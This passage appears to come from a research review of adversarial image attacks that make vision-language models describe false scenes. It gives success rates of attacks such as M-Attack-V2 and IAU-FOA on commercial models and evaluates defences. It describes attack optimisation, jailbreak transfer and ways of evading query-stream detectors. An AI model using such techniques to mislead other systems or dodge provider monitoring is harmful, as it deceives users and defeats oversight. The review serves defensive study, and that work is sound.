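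Zhao and colleagues tested all four methods on current models with ε = 16/255. AttackVLM succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the method from the Bard study succeeded in 11% to 17%. M-Attack succeeded in 40% of attempts on both GPT models and 85% on Claude, while FOA-Attack succeeded in 44% and 45% on the GPT models and 87% on Claude. The newer attacks keep the basic idea of AttackVLM, so the improvement must come from better surrogates and more stable optimisation.

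### Results on current commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on 100 image pairs with ε = 16/255. The table below shows the ASR at the lenient threshold of 0.3, the share of answers that contained at least half of the target's keywords, and the share that contained all of them. The last two columns show the ASR on 1,000 pairs and the ASR on 100 pairs after the researchers added two surrogates from outside the CLIP family.

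| Target model | ASR | Half the keywords | All keywords | ASR, 1,000 pairs | ASR, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% | 52% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 57% | 18% | 61% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% | not tested | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 79% | 35% | 88% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 83% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

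By the lenient measure, the attack nearly always succeeded on the Claude, Gemini and Grok models, but fewer than half of their answers contained every keyword. On GPT-6 Astra, only about one answer in five contained every keyword. An attacker is therefore much more likely to get a model to mention the right kind of object than to get it to describe a complete scene.

The additional surrogates raised the success rate on the three GPT models by 7 to 14 percentage points. They also increased the share of answers with all keywords from 20% to 29% on GPT-6 Astra and from 16% to 28% on GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that the earlier surrogates had limited the attack, and that an attacker could achieve even higher rates on these models.

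Surrogates do not fully explain why some attacks succeed more often than others, though. With the same surrogates, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 74% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra, while MPCAttack, a competing attack from 2026, succeeded on 48%.

Preparing the pictures takes little compute. A lighter version of M-Attack-V2, with fewer crops than in the main tests, took 24 seconds per picture on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The Bard study's method took about nine minutes.

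Reducing ε makes the attack much weaker, as the success rates from a separate set of tests show.

| ε | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 94% | 100% |

At ε = 4/255, only 4% or 5% of the answers from the GPT models contained all the keywords. The results on Qwen3-VL in the first section showed that white-box attacks can replace the content of a picture at this budget. Without the weights, an attacker has a less accurate direction and must compensate with larger pixel changes.

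Longer reasoning did little to protect the models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts on GPT-5 across three levels of reasoning effort. It also succeeded in 98% of attempts on o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning. In one example, o3 marked the central area as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target.

The attack also worked when the originals were chest X-rays and aerial images, succeeding in 73% to 97% of attempts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. The targets were the same everyday pictures as before, so a success meant that the model described an X-ray as something entirely different. A doctor would probably notice such an error, and the test does not show whether an attacker could produce a plausible false diagnosis.

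### How stable the rates are

The results on GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16/255 differ between tables that apparently describe the same attack. Zhao and colleagues report 60% in the main comparison, 68% in the tests of ε and 69% in a test of step sizes. With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance could account for the difference. On GPT-6 Luna, the rates are 76%, 58% and 72%. A gap of 18 points would be unusual even between two independent sets of pictures, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it.

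The rates on 1,000 pairs are more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for the GPT models. They are lower on all five models tested, which may not be due to chance. Jia, Qin and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared three attacks on six commercial models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). The average success rates were 64%, 69% and 86% on 100 pairs, and 54%, 59% and 75% on 1,000 pairs. All three attacks lost about ten points, so the small set was probably easier, and the gap does not come only from tuning one attack to that set.

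A better estimate of M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore slightly more than half, rather than 60%. The ranking of the attacks is more certain, because M-Attack-V2 beat the older methods on every model in both tests.

### Differences between model generations

M-Attack succeeded in 98% of attempts on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the answers from GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to score those from GPT-6 Astra. The drop suggests that newer GPT models are harder to fool, but a stricter judge would also lower the success rate, even if both models gave equally wrong descriptions.

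The new judge probably does not explain most of the fall. It also scored M-Attack's results on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, with success rates of 85%, 88% and 95%. A judge that was strict with every answer would have lowered these rates too. It could still score the GPT answers differently, for instance if they were vaguer. Rescoring the old GPT-5 answers with the new judge would show how much the change of judge matters.

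Jia and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 pairs, using GPT-4o as the only judge and requiring a similarity of at least 0.5. The table shows the success rates of four attacks, including their new one, IAU-FOA.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.5% | 53.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 29.6% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 47.4% | 58.1% |
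| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3% | 45.4% | 52.5% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| IAU-FOA | 67.2% | 69.6% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% |

GPT models therefore seem to have become harder to attack before GPT-6. The table does not include GPT-5, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's VISTA attack still succeeded against it on 69% of pictures at the same threshold. The studies used different attacks and pictures, so how far the success rate fell is uncertain.

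Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 did better on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4, then fell to between 25% and 32% on three GPT-5.6 models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its score rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the judge also changed. In tests by Jia and colleagues, its score fell only from 72% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% on Claude Opus 5, and rose slightly between two generations of Gemini Flash.

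A low success rate may also be due more to the attack than to the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 9% of pictures at a threshold of 0.3. Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% on the same model at the stricter threshold of 0.5. They used five surrogates for M-Attack, including two from outside the CLIP family, which may account for much of the difference.

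Outsiders can't tell why GPT models changed. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra divide images differently. OpenAI may also have replaced the encoder or trained the models on altered images. Any of these changes could make today's surrogates a poorer match for the GPT models.

### Newer attacks

IAU-FOA recovered much of what the older attacks had lost on GPT models. On the three GPT-5.6 models, it succeeded in 56% to 61% of attempts, about twice the rate of M-Attack-V2. Jia and colleagues developed it from their own FOA-Attack. Besides matching the vector for the whole picture, it sorts the patch vectors of each picture into groups and matches the groups. The local part of the loss is

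Σ P_ij (1 − S_ij)

where S_ij is the cosine similarity between group i in the altered picture and group j in the target, and P_ij is the weight given to that match. The weights come from optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost. Ordinary optimal transport gives every group a fixed share of the total weight, even a patch of background with no counterpart in the target. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for groups without a good match.

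The attack also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered picture during optimisation. This had the largest effect of any component, and removing it reduced the average success rate on six commercial models from 86% to 68% on the small set of 100 pairs. Removing the local matching reduced it to 69%. Both results fit the explanation for crops, because they show that pictures transfer better if they match the target under many conditions and in many places.

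IAU-FOA's results cannot be compared directly with M-Attack-V2's main results because the studies used different judges, thresholds and target models. Nobody has reported IAU-FOA's success rate on GPT-6. But IAU-FOA beat M-Attack-V2 by a large margin in tests that included both, so M-Attack-V2 is no longer the strongest known attack.

*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues) pulls the altered picture towards the target and also pushes it away from the content of the original. With ε = 16/255, the paper reports an average success rate of 83.1% on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The rate was 95.6% on GPT-4o, which implies an average of about 77% on the other two. GPT-4o is no longer a good test for comparing strong attacks, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it on 99% of pairs.

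*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has an easier goal, which is to spoil a model's description of a picture without making the model describe a chosen scene. At ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded on 80% of pictures with GPT-4o, 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% with GPT-5.4. This ε is an average over the picture, and the attack makes larger changes in important regions. The high rate on GPT-5.4 shows that a model can be easy to confuse even when attempts to make it describe a chosen false scene fail fairly often.

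Their analysis also helps explain why transfer fails. They ranked the patches of each picture by importance and compared the top fifth for different models. LLaVA and a CLIP encoder shared about 20% of these patches, which is what chance would give. A map of the patches most relevant to a written caption shared about 36% with LLaVA. Covering the patches on this map also damaged the models' captions more than covering random patches did. Models may therefore overlap more in which regions they match to the caption than in which regions matter to their own calculations.

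### Changing one object and keeping the rest

An attacker may want to alter one detail without replacing the scene. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes an attack that adds or removes an object in a model's description and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. It was designed for models that control vehicles and robots, where a completely false scene can defeat the attacker's purpose. If a driving system receives what appears to be a plate of fruit, it may report an error and make no decision. If only a pedestrian is missing, the system could make a normal but dangerous decision.

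The main experiments assumed that the attacker had the target's encoder. At ε = 8/255, *ADVEDM* removed the chosen object in 77% of attempts and added one in 70%. The models still mentioned about 67% of the other objects after a removal and 72% after an addition. Three older attacks changed the description of the chosen object in 74% to 85% of attempts, but the models then mentioned fewer than 20% of the others. In two sets of driving scenes, *ADVEDM* produced the intended wrong decision in 72% to 81% of attempts, compared with 14% to 20% for the older attacks.

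Adding or removing an object became less reliable without the target's encoder. The researchers used four public encoders and doubled ε to 16/255, but success still fell by about 20 percentage points for removal and 30 for addition. Removal worked in 58% of attempts on GPT-4o, 55% on Gemini and 60% on Claude. A model may also leave an object out of a short description of an unaltered picture, so the attack may not have caused some of these successes. Addition, where success fell more, is a clearer test of control.

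These tests used models from 2024 and a transfer method from the Bard study. Newer methods would probably do better, but the larger drop for adding an object is consistent with M-Attack-V2's low keyword rates. The general subject of a picture seems to transfer more easily than its details.

### Why false scenes transfer when jailbreaks do not

The most plausible explanation is that VLMs share visual meaning but not the internal signals that make them follow harmful requests. Encoders learn from captioned pictures, so they all need features that distinguish a dog from a car. Developers then train each language model to describe the vectors that ordinary pictures produce. If an altered picture produces vectors like those of a dog, the model describes a dog, as it was trained to.

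The effect of a jailbreak image, by contrast, depends on how a particular connector and language model respond to unusual vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, so the differences that stopped them probably arise after the encoder. An attack that only matches one picture to another does not have to control those later steps.

Several findings fit this account. Zhao and colleagues saw clearer shapes from the target in the pixel changes of successful images, so the attack may work partly by drawing a faint version of the target. Jia and colleagues found that, on the commercial models, the original and target images were only slightly more similar before successful attacks (0.475 on average) than before failed ones (0.466). The attack therefore appears to add new content, not just exaggerate what the two images already shared.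 Even among jailbreaks, the images by Cui and colleagues that transferred best had developed letter-like shapes, which many VLMs have learned to read.

But the experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results. A universal jailbreak has to produce useful harmful answers to many requests, while a false scene has to work with only one request for a description, and a lenient judge accepts a broad match. Commercial services may also filter harmful requests, but they have no obvious reason to block a mistaken description of a harmless scene. Filters cannot explain the failures between open models, where Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even to models without safety training.

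This explanation remains an inference, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of attack under the same conditions. A direct test would prepare false scenes and jailbreaks with the same surrogates and ε, then try them on the same target models. It could also include images meant to change behaviour harmlessly, such as by making a model answer every question in French. If these images also failed to transfer, the obstacle would be controlling behaviour in general. If they transferred as easily as false scenes, safety training and the difficulty of producing harmful answers would become more likely explanations.

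## What image handling, defences and human eyes take away

In the tests of commercial models described so far, researchers sent altered pictures straight to the model. In everyday use, a website or app may resize, crop or compress a picture first, and a provider may add defences. How much these steps protect a model depends on whether they still work against an adaptive attacker, who knows about them and prepares the picture to survive them. Testing a step only against attackers who ignore it can make it look much more effective than it is.

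### Resizing and cropping

Shrinking a picture to half its width and height replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with roughly its average. Suppose an attack changes every pixel value by 16 levels. If two values in a block rise and two fall, the changes cancel. If the directions are random, the typical remaining change is 8 levels, because averaging four independent changes halves their size. If all four values move the same way, the full 16 levels remain. Shrinking therefore weakens fine patterns much more than smooth ones.

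Resizing also changes how much of the original picture each patch covers. On Claude models that shrink a screenshot from 1,920 to 1,456 pixels wide, a patch spans about 37 pixels of the original's width, compared with 28 on newer models that keep the full size. An attack image that depends on one of these scales could fail when the provider updates the model. Providers may also process images in ways they don't document, so an outsider may not be able to reproduce the whole process.

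Despite this uncertainty, attacks have made models describe false scenes. Zhao and colleagues tested commercial models through the providers' public interfaces, so their success rates reflect any processing the providers apply. M-Attack-V2's crops also make its pictures less dependent on one size or position. An attacker who uploads a picture directly can choose a size that the service doesn't need to shrink. But if an agent sees the picture in a screenshot of a web page, the browser window and page layout affect its size.

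Jailbreak images are probably more vulnerable to such handling. Lin and colleagues found that small pixel changes could disable them even on the model they were made for.

### Compression

JPEG compression also affects fine patterns most. It divides a picture into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from smooth to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At quality 75 out of 100, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 5 for some smooth patterns to 61 for some fine ones. If an attack randomly raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 16 levels, the strength of each pattern typically changes by 16. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 61 usually removes such a change, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 mostly preserves it.

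An attack limited to 2 levels typically changes each pattern's strength by only 2, which is less than any of the rounding steps. Compression should therefore protect better against small changes than large ones, and the available results fit this. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) tested JPEG compression against a white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5 with ε = 2/255. Compression raised the model's accuracy on attacked pictures from 25% to 51% in an image classification test and from 45% to 68% on questions about pictures.

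Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against M-Attack-V2 with ε = 16/255, and the compression made much less difference. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on three models from the 2025 generation, with JPEG and with two strengths of diffusion purification, which partly redraws the picture.

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
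| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

The one-point difference on Claude 3.7 could easily be chance, but the drop on Gemini 2.5 is hard to explain by chance. Compression also removed some detail from the false scenes. On GPT-4o, the share of answers containing all the target's keywords fell from 40% to 20%, although the ASR hardly changed.

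After JPEG compression, the older M-Attack still succeeded on 91% of pictures with GPT-4o, but on only 34% with Claude 3.7. Neither attack accounted for compression when preparing the pictures, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### Purification

Diffusion purification uses an image generator that has learned to remove random noise from pictures in small steps. The defender adds noise to the incoming picture to hide the attacker's changes, and the generator then removes the noise, ideally leaving the picture as it was before the attack. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the real content, which the generator has to guess.

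Zhao and colleagues used 25 steps for light purification and 75 for strong. In the most common noise schedule, which has 1,000 steps, the first 25 add noise with a standard deviation of about 12 brightness levels, and the first 75 add about 31. M-Attack-V2 changes pixel values by about 10 levels on average. If the researchers used this schedule, the light noise was about as large as the attack and the strong noise about three times as large. This would explain why light purification only weakened the attack while strong purification nearly stopped it.

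The remaining 6% to 8% may not be due to the attack. The much weaker AnyAttack scored 3% to 7% on the same models after strong purification, so some of these successes were probably accidental matches.

However, Zhao and colleagues describe strong purification as close to generating the image anew. That may do no harm to a picture of a dog, but it could replace a digit on an invoice with a plausible but wrong one. They don't report how accurate the model is on ordinary pictures after purification, or how much delay purification adds. Each step normally requires a pass through a large network, so 75 steps per picture could mean a lot of computation for a busy service.

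Their attack was not adaptive either. An attacker who expected purification could include it in the optimisation, much as M-Attack-V2 includes crops. This would take more computation, and nobody has shown how much it would raise the success rates in the table.

### What people notice

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the altered pictures. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and labelled each one as altered or clean. At ε = 16/255, they identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At ε = 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

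These participants knew that some pictures were altered and were looking for them. People who are not expecting an attack would probably notice fewer. If only one picture in 1,000 were altered at ε = 16/255, even a careful reviewer with the participants' error rates would flag about 48 clean pictures for every altered one.

Stronger attacks can be harder to see. In a second study, Zhao and colleagues showed people 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. Participants chose 84% of the pictures made with AnyAttack and 54% of those made with the 2023 method from the Bard study, but only 32% of those made with M-Attack-V2. All four attacks used the same ε, but M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by about 10 levels on average, compared with 14 and 15 for the two older methods.

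A VLM may extract data from thousands of scanned forms, or operate software from screenshots, without anyone looking at the images. An attacker then doesn't need to keep the changes invisible and can exceed 16/255 or use an obvious patch, so success rates at small budgets may understate the risk.

A person who sees both the picture and the model's answer has a much easier task than the participants in these studies. If the model describes a photograph of a waterbird as a rusty metal object, the person can tell that the answer is wrong without noticing faint pixel changes. This check works less well when the error is in a small detail, or when the user relies on the model because they cannot see or interpret the picture themselves.

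### Encoders trained on altered pictures

Another defence is to make the vision encoder less sensitive to small changes. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the encoder during training and adjusts its weights to resist the attack:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(x′, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, x′ is any version of a training picture x within the budget ε, and L measures the error. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the most damaging version of each picture, and an outer step, which reduces the error on those versions.

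*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to CLIP's encoder. Its method, DAFT, trains the encoder to reduce two measures of error. The first is the distance between the encoder's vector for the altered picture and the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. The second falls when the encoder places the altered picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. The developer can then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

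The next table shows LLaVA's average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures. It also includes FARE, a 2024 method that uses only the first measure of error.

| Attack | Original encoder | FARE | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| ε = 2/255 | 2.5% | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| ε = 4/255 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| ε = 8/255 | 0.0% | 15.2% | 16.6% |

DAFT greatly improves on the original encoder but only slightly on FARE. In this demanding test, the attacker had the defended model's weights and computed the image changes directly on that model, so the results do not depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence. But the attacker only tried to make answers wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not test ε = 16/255, the usual perturbation budget for making commercial models describe false scenes.

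DAFT also makes the model worse at some ordinary tasks. Without any attack, accuracy on questions that require reading text in a picture fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. An encoder that ignores small pixel changes may also miss the small differences between letters, which would be a serious drawback for reading forms or screenshots. But accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.4% on a set of questions that blind people had asked about pictures.

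Such encoders may protect better against images prepared on other models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 200 pictures that earlier researchers had altered at ε = 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Each question offered 30 possible labels. The ordinary version scored 69.5% on the clean pictures and 38.0% on the altered ones. With a FARE encoder, it scored 61.5% and 56.0%. Delta2, a version with much more extensive adversarial training, scored 62.0% on both.

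McDonald and colleagues also attacked Delta2, trying to make it describe a round football as a cube. The attack failed at ε = 16/255, with access to the model's weights. It succeeded at 64/255, but by making the ball look like a cube. A robust encoder can thus force an attacker to make changes that a person would also recognise.

These results come from small open models and pictures from 2023. Nobody has reported how newer attacks such as M-Attack-V2 perform against Delta2 or DAFT, or whether robust encoders would make better surrogates for an attacker. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not apply directly to closed models, although a provider could train its own encoder in a similar way.

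### Changing the prompt

In most VLMs, the encoder processes the image independently of the prompt, so a new prompt changes how the language model uses the image vectors but does not change the vectors themselves. This may be why Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that rewording a request for a description hardly affected their false scenes.

Xu and colleagues tried to use the prompt as a defence. In their method, PDA, a separate language model rewords a question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15, and the language model combines the three answers for each version into one. The final answer is the majority answer among those five.

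Under a white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 2/255, PDA raised accuracy on questions about pictures from 44.5% to 75.4%. Rewording the question and combining ten answers, without splitting the question into simpler ones, gave only 45.2%. Voting helps little when most answers are wrong. If five independent answers to a yes-or-no question each had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 41% of the time. Most of PDA's benefit therefore probably comes from asking simpler questions.

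In image classification, PDA raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 24.8% to 57.0%, but it also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%. Part of the gain was therefore a general improvement, not resistance to the attack. Captions of attacked pictures improved very little, with their average similarity to correct descriptions rising from 0.753 to 0.774. Without the defence, captions of clean pictures scored 0.858.

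Xu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, who averaged the gradient over many rewordings, many ways of splitting the question, or both. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% on classification and between 70% and 74% on question answering. Oddly, the attack that averaged over both was weaker on question answering than the one that averaged only over ways of splitting. The attacks may not have been as strong as possible, so these figures do not establish how well PDA would withstand a stronger attack.

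PDA also improved results on commercial models when Xu and colleagues sent them pictures altered on LLaVA. For example, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% in classification and from 81% to 90% in question answering. Xu and colleagues do not report these models' accuracy on clean pictures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from countering the attack.

A convincing false scene could be harder for PDA to correct. If the image vectors closely resemble those of a dog, the model may answer every simple question as though the picture showed a dog, and the answers would agree with each other. Xu and colleagues did not test M-Attack or its successors, and PDA improved captions only slightly, which gives little reason to expect a large effect on false descriptions.

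The full method increased the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds in one test. A simpler version, which reworded the question without splitting it and counted votes, took 5.5 seconds. It did well in classification, where it could also reword the answer options, but less well on general questions.

Telling a model to be careful can make it easier to attack. McDonald and colleagues used a white-box attack to try to make models repeat an insult written in a picture. Over two runs, adding an instruction to ignore any text in the picture made the ordinary LLaVA easier to attack but Delta2 harder. A model may need a robust encoder before it can follow such an instruction on an altered picture.

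### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning could protect models from many text attacks. When o1-preview and o1-mini spent more computation on each answer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in several tests, including one with malicious instructions on web pages.

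More reasoning helped much less with pictures. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of o1 the same altered Bard pictures and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. According to McDonald and colleagues, the success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. More reasoning also improved accuracy on the clean pictures, so some of the gain may come from better classification in general.

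Longer reasoning seems to offer less protection against newer attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in at least 96% of attempts on o3, which can zoom in on a picture, and on GPT-5 at every level of reasoning effort. The older M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 98% at low effort to 93% at high effort, but with 100 pictures this difference could be due to chance. The defence failed even though neither attack was adapted to longer reasoning.

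The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the OpenAI test, the model chose from a given set of labels, while in the newer tests, models had to describe images altered to convey a particular false scene. Reasoning may help a model choose between labels when the evidence is confusing, but it has little correct information to draw on if the image vectors consistently represent the wrong object. Zooming in may not help either, because M-Attack-V2 is designed to make every crop resemble the target.

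A model can recognise a malicious text instruction and ignore it, but an altered picture makes the misleading information part of what the model perceives.

McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning helped more when the encoder was already robust. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the altered Bard pictures from 62.0% to 73.0% with Delta2, and from 56.0% to 65.5% with the FARE encoder. The ordinary LLaVA improved from 38.0% to 44.5%, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. A larger reasoning model also gained significantly from thousands of extra tokens only after the researchers made its encoder more robust.

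Xu and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step reasoning raised an ordinary LLaVA's accuracy on attacked pictures from 25% to 53% in classification, almost as much as PDA did, but only from 45% to 51% in question answering. The attack used a small ε, and they do not describe adapting it to the longer answers that reasoning produces. Reasoning can therefore help an unprotected model on some tasks, but not reliably on others.

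### Detecting streams of similar queries

A provider can also look for attackers instead of altered pictures. An attacker who estimates a gradient by querying the model has to send many slightly different versions of one picture. A detector can store a compact record of recent pictures and flag a customer who sends too many similar ones.

Harmless customers also send series of very similar pictures. An agent may send screenshots in which only the cursor has moved, and neighbouring video frames are often almost identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) examines this problem using 100 sequences of 50 queries for each type of behaviour. One harmless type consisted of a single picture with different random noise added each time. Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on picture similarity, flagged every sequence of highly similar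 pictures. Making it less sensitive reduced false alarms but caused it to miss more attacks.

The new detector adds a second phase that filters out the harmless sequences. It detected attacks at a rate comparable to Blacklight's and raised no false alarms. But zero false alarms in 100 sequences of a given type is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for a service with millions of customers. The method also uses soft labels, the scores a classifier gives to each possible answer. A VLM that writes free text has no fixed list of possible answers to score, so a provider would have to adapt the method.

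An attacker who knows about such a detector can make the queries less alike or spread them over time and across accounts. This may require more queries or make the gradient estimate less accurate, so detection can still make an attack harder. Detection does not protect against an attacker who prepares a picture entirely on surrogates and sends it once, as in the most successful tests of false scenes.

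## What surveys, field tests and incidents show about practical use

Attackers could use optimised pixels without much computing power. A lighter version of M-Attack-V2 prepares a picture in 24 seconds on one consumer graphics card, without querying the target model. Whether anyone uses such pictures outside research depends on what attackers want a model to do and whether an easier method would work just as well. The evidence on practical use comes from surveys of the research, collections of incidents and tests on software agents.

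### What the surveys count

A Google Scholar search by Dai and colleagues found about 2,670 papers from 2024 on attacks against VLMs. Of the nine large VLMs their survey lists as common targets, seven are open models and the other two are GPT-4V and Gemini. The survey also names the main target of each representative attack. A commercial model is the main target of one of the five text-in-image attacks and none of the ten attacks that alter pixels. Researchers often try an attack on several models, so these figures probably understate how many attacks they tested on commercial ones.

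Dai and colleagues conclude that attack research is poorly connected to real-world use, mainly because many attacks need too much computing power and time. This criticism may have been fair in early 2025, but it does not apply to an attack that takes 24 seconds. They also complain that researchers test attacks on too few models to show how well the attacks transfer. Later studies of false scenes partly address this by testing six or more commercial models.

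*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, classifying 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, four as grey-box and nine as a mixture. The black-box category also includes attacks that use speech, contaminated training data or readable words, so its majority does not show that optimised pixels usually work on hidden models. Only four entries give a result for a commercial or closed-source model, but the true number is higher because most entries do not name the target.

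The access labels are also unreliable. Jain and colleagues list *Jailbreak in Pieces*, a 2023 attack, as grey-box in one table and black-box in another. The attack alters a picture so that a vision encoder gives it vectors like those of harmful content, then adds a harmless-looking prompt. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's, so "shared public encoder" describes the access best. Jain and colleagues give a success rate of 85% to 87%. This is consistent with the failed transfers that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, because their images had to make models comply with harmful requests in the text, whereas the picture in *Jailbreak in Pieces* conveys the harmful content itself.

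A third survey comes from a different group than the one behind M-Attack. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 23 attack studies and argue that attackers now need only partial access to a system, meaning that changing one type of input, such as the image, can be enough to compromise the whole system. The attacker may still need the model's weights. Their examples include the universal jailbreak image by Qi and colleagues and the attacks in *Image Hijacks*, which relied on gradients from the complete model. The survey reports no success rates and does not show which attacks researchers tried on commercial systems.

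### Repeated figures and new measurements

Jain and colleagues repeat results from the original papers and do not test the attacks themselves, so their survey can be accurate about those papers and still mislead readers about what works now. Their table mixes success rates, falls in accuracy and similarity scores, which makes its rows hard to compare. For the 2023 study of Google's Bard, it lists success rates of 22% on Bard, 26% on Bing, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE, a Chinese chatbot. For AttackVLM, it describes the success rate only as high. Yet when Zhao and colleagues tried AttackVLM on three current commercial models, it succeeded in at most 3% of attempts.

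The review of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues includes new measurements, but only for image classifiers. They compared more than a hundred attacks under the same settings against eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, none of them commercial systems. Some newer attacks did no better than older ones, which suggests that earlier papers had compared them unfairly.

The table shows how often four attacks prepared on ResNet-50 produced the wrong label the attacker chose. The first column of results covers the seven other ordinary classifiers. The defences are a network that tries to remove adversarial noise (HGD), adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which averages predictions over noisy copies of the picture) and diffusion purification.

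| Attack | Ordinary classifiers | HGD | Adversarial training | Smoothing | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 42–94% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Everywhere | 23–73% | 56.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CFM | 22–64% | 54.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| OPS | 13–34% | 70.0% | 45.2% | 36.3% | 39.1% |

The first three attacks often transferred well to ordinary classifiers, but three of the four defences stopped them almost completely. Puzzlingly, OPS did better on defended models than on ordinary ones. Its rates on the defended models resemble those of untargeted attacks, so this row may count any wrong label as a success.

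Commercial VLMs probably lack defences as strong as the best of these, since attacks such as M-Attack-V2 succeed so often. Providers may have avoided them because they reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures or slow the service down. The comparison is loose, though, because a classifier must choose one exact label, while the usual test of whether a VLM describes a false scene accepts a broad match.

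Wang and colleagues also criticise studies that test pictures with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. They recommend saving each picture as a PNG or JPG file before testing it. Success rates measured without this step may overstate how often an attack works when the attacker has to upload a file.

### Whether anyone has used optimised pixels in a real attack

None of these surveys documents a malicious attacker using optimised pixels against a deployed VLM. Jain and colleagues would have left out most such cases anyway, because they excluded blog posts, technical reports and anecdotal accounts, which security companies often use to describe incidents.

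*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. Most come from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. The paper gives several reasons why such cases can overstate the risk. Sometimes the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to attack it. The Bard experiments fit this second description, since few people would gain anything by making a chatbot describe a photograph wrongly. The paper cannot show whether anyone has attacked the many VLM services launched since 2023.

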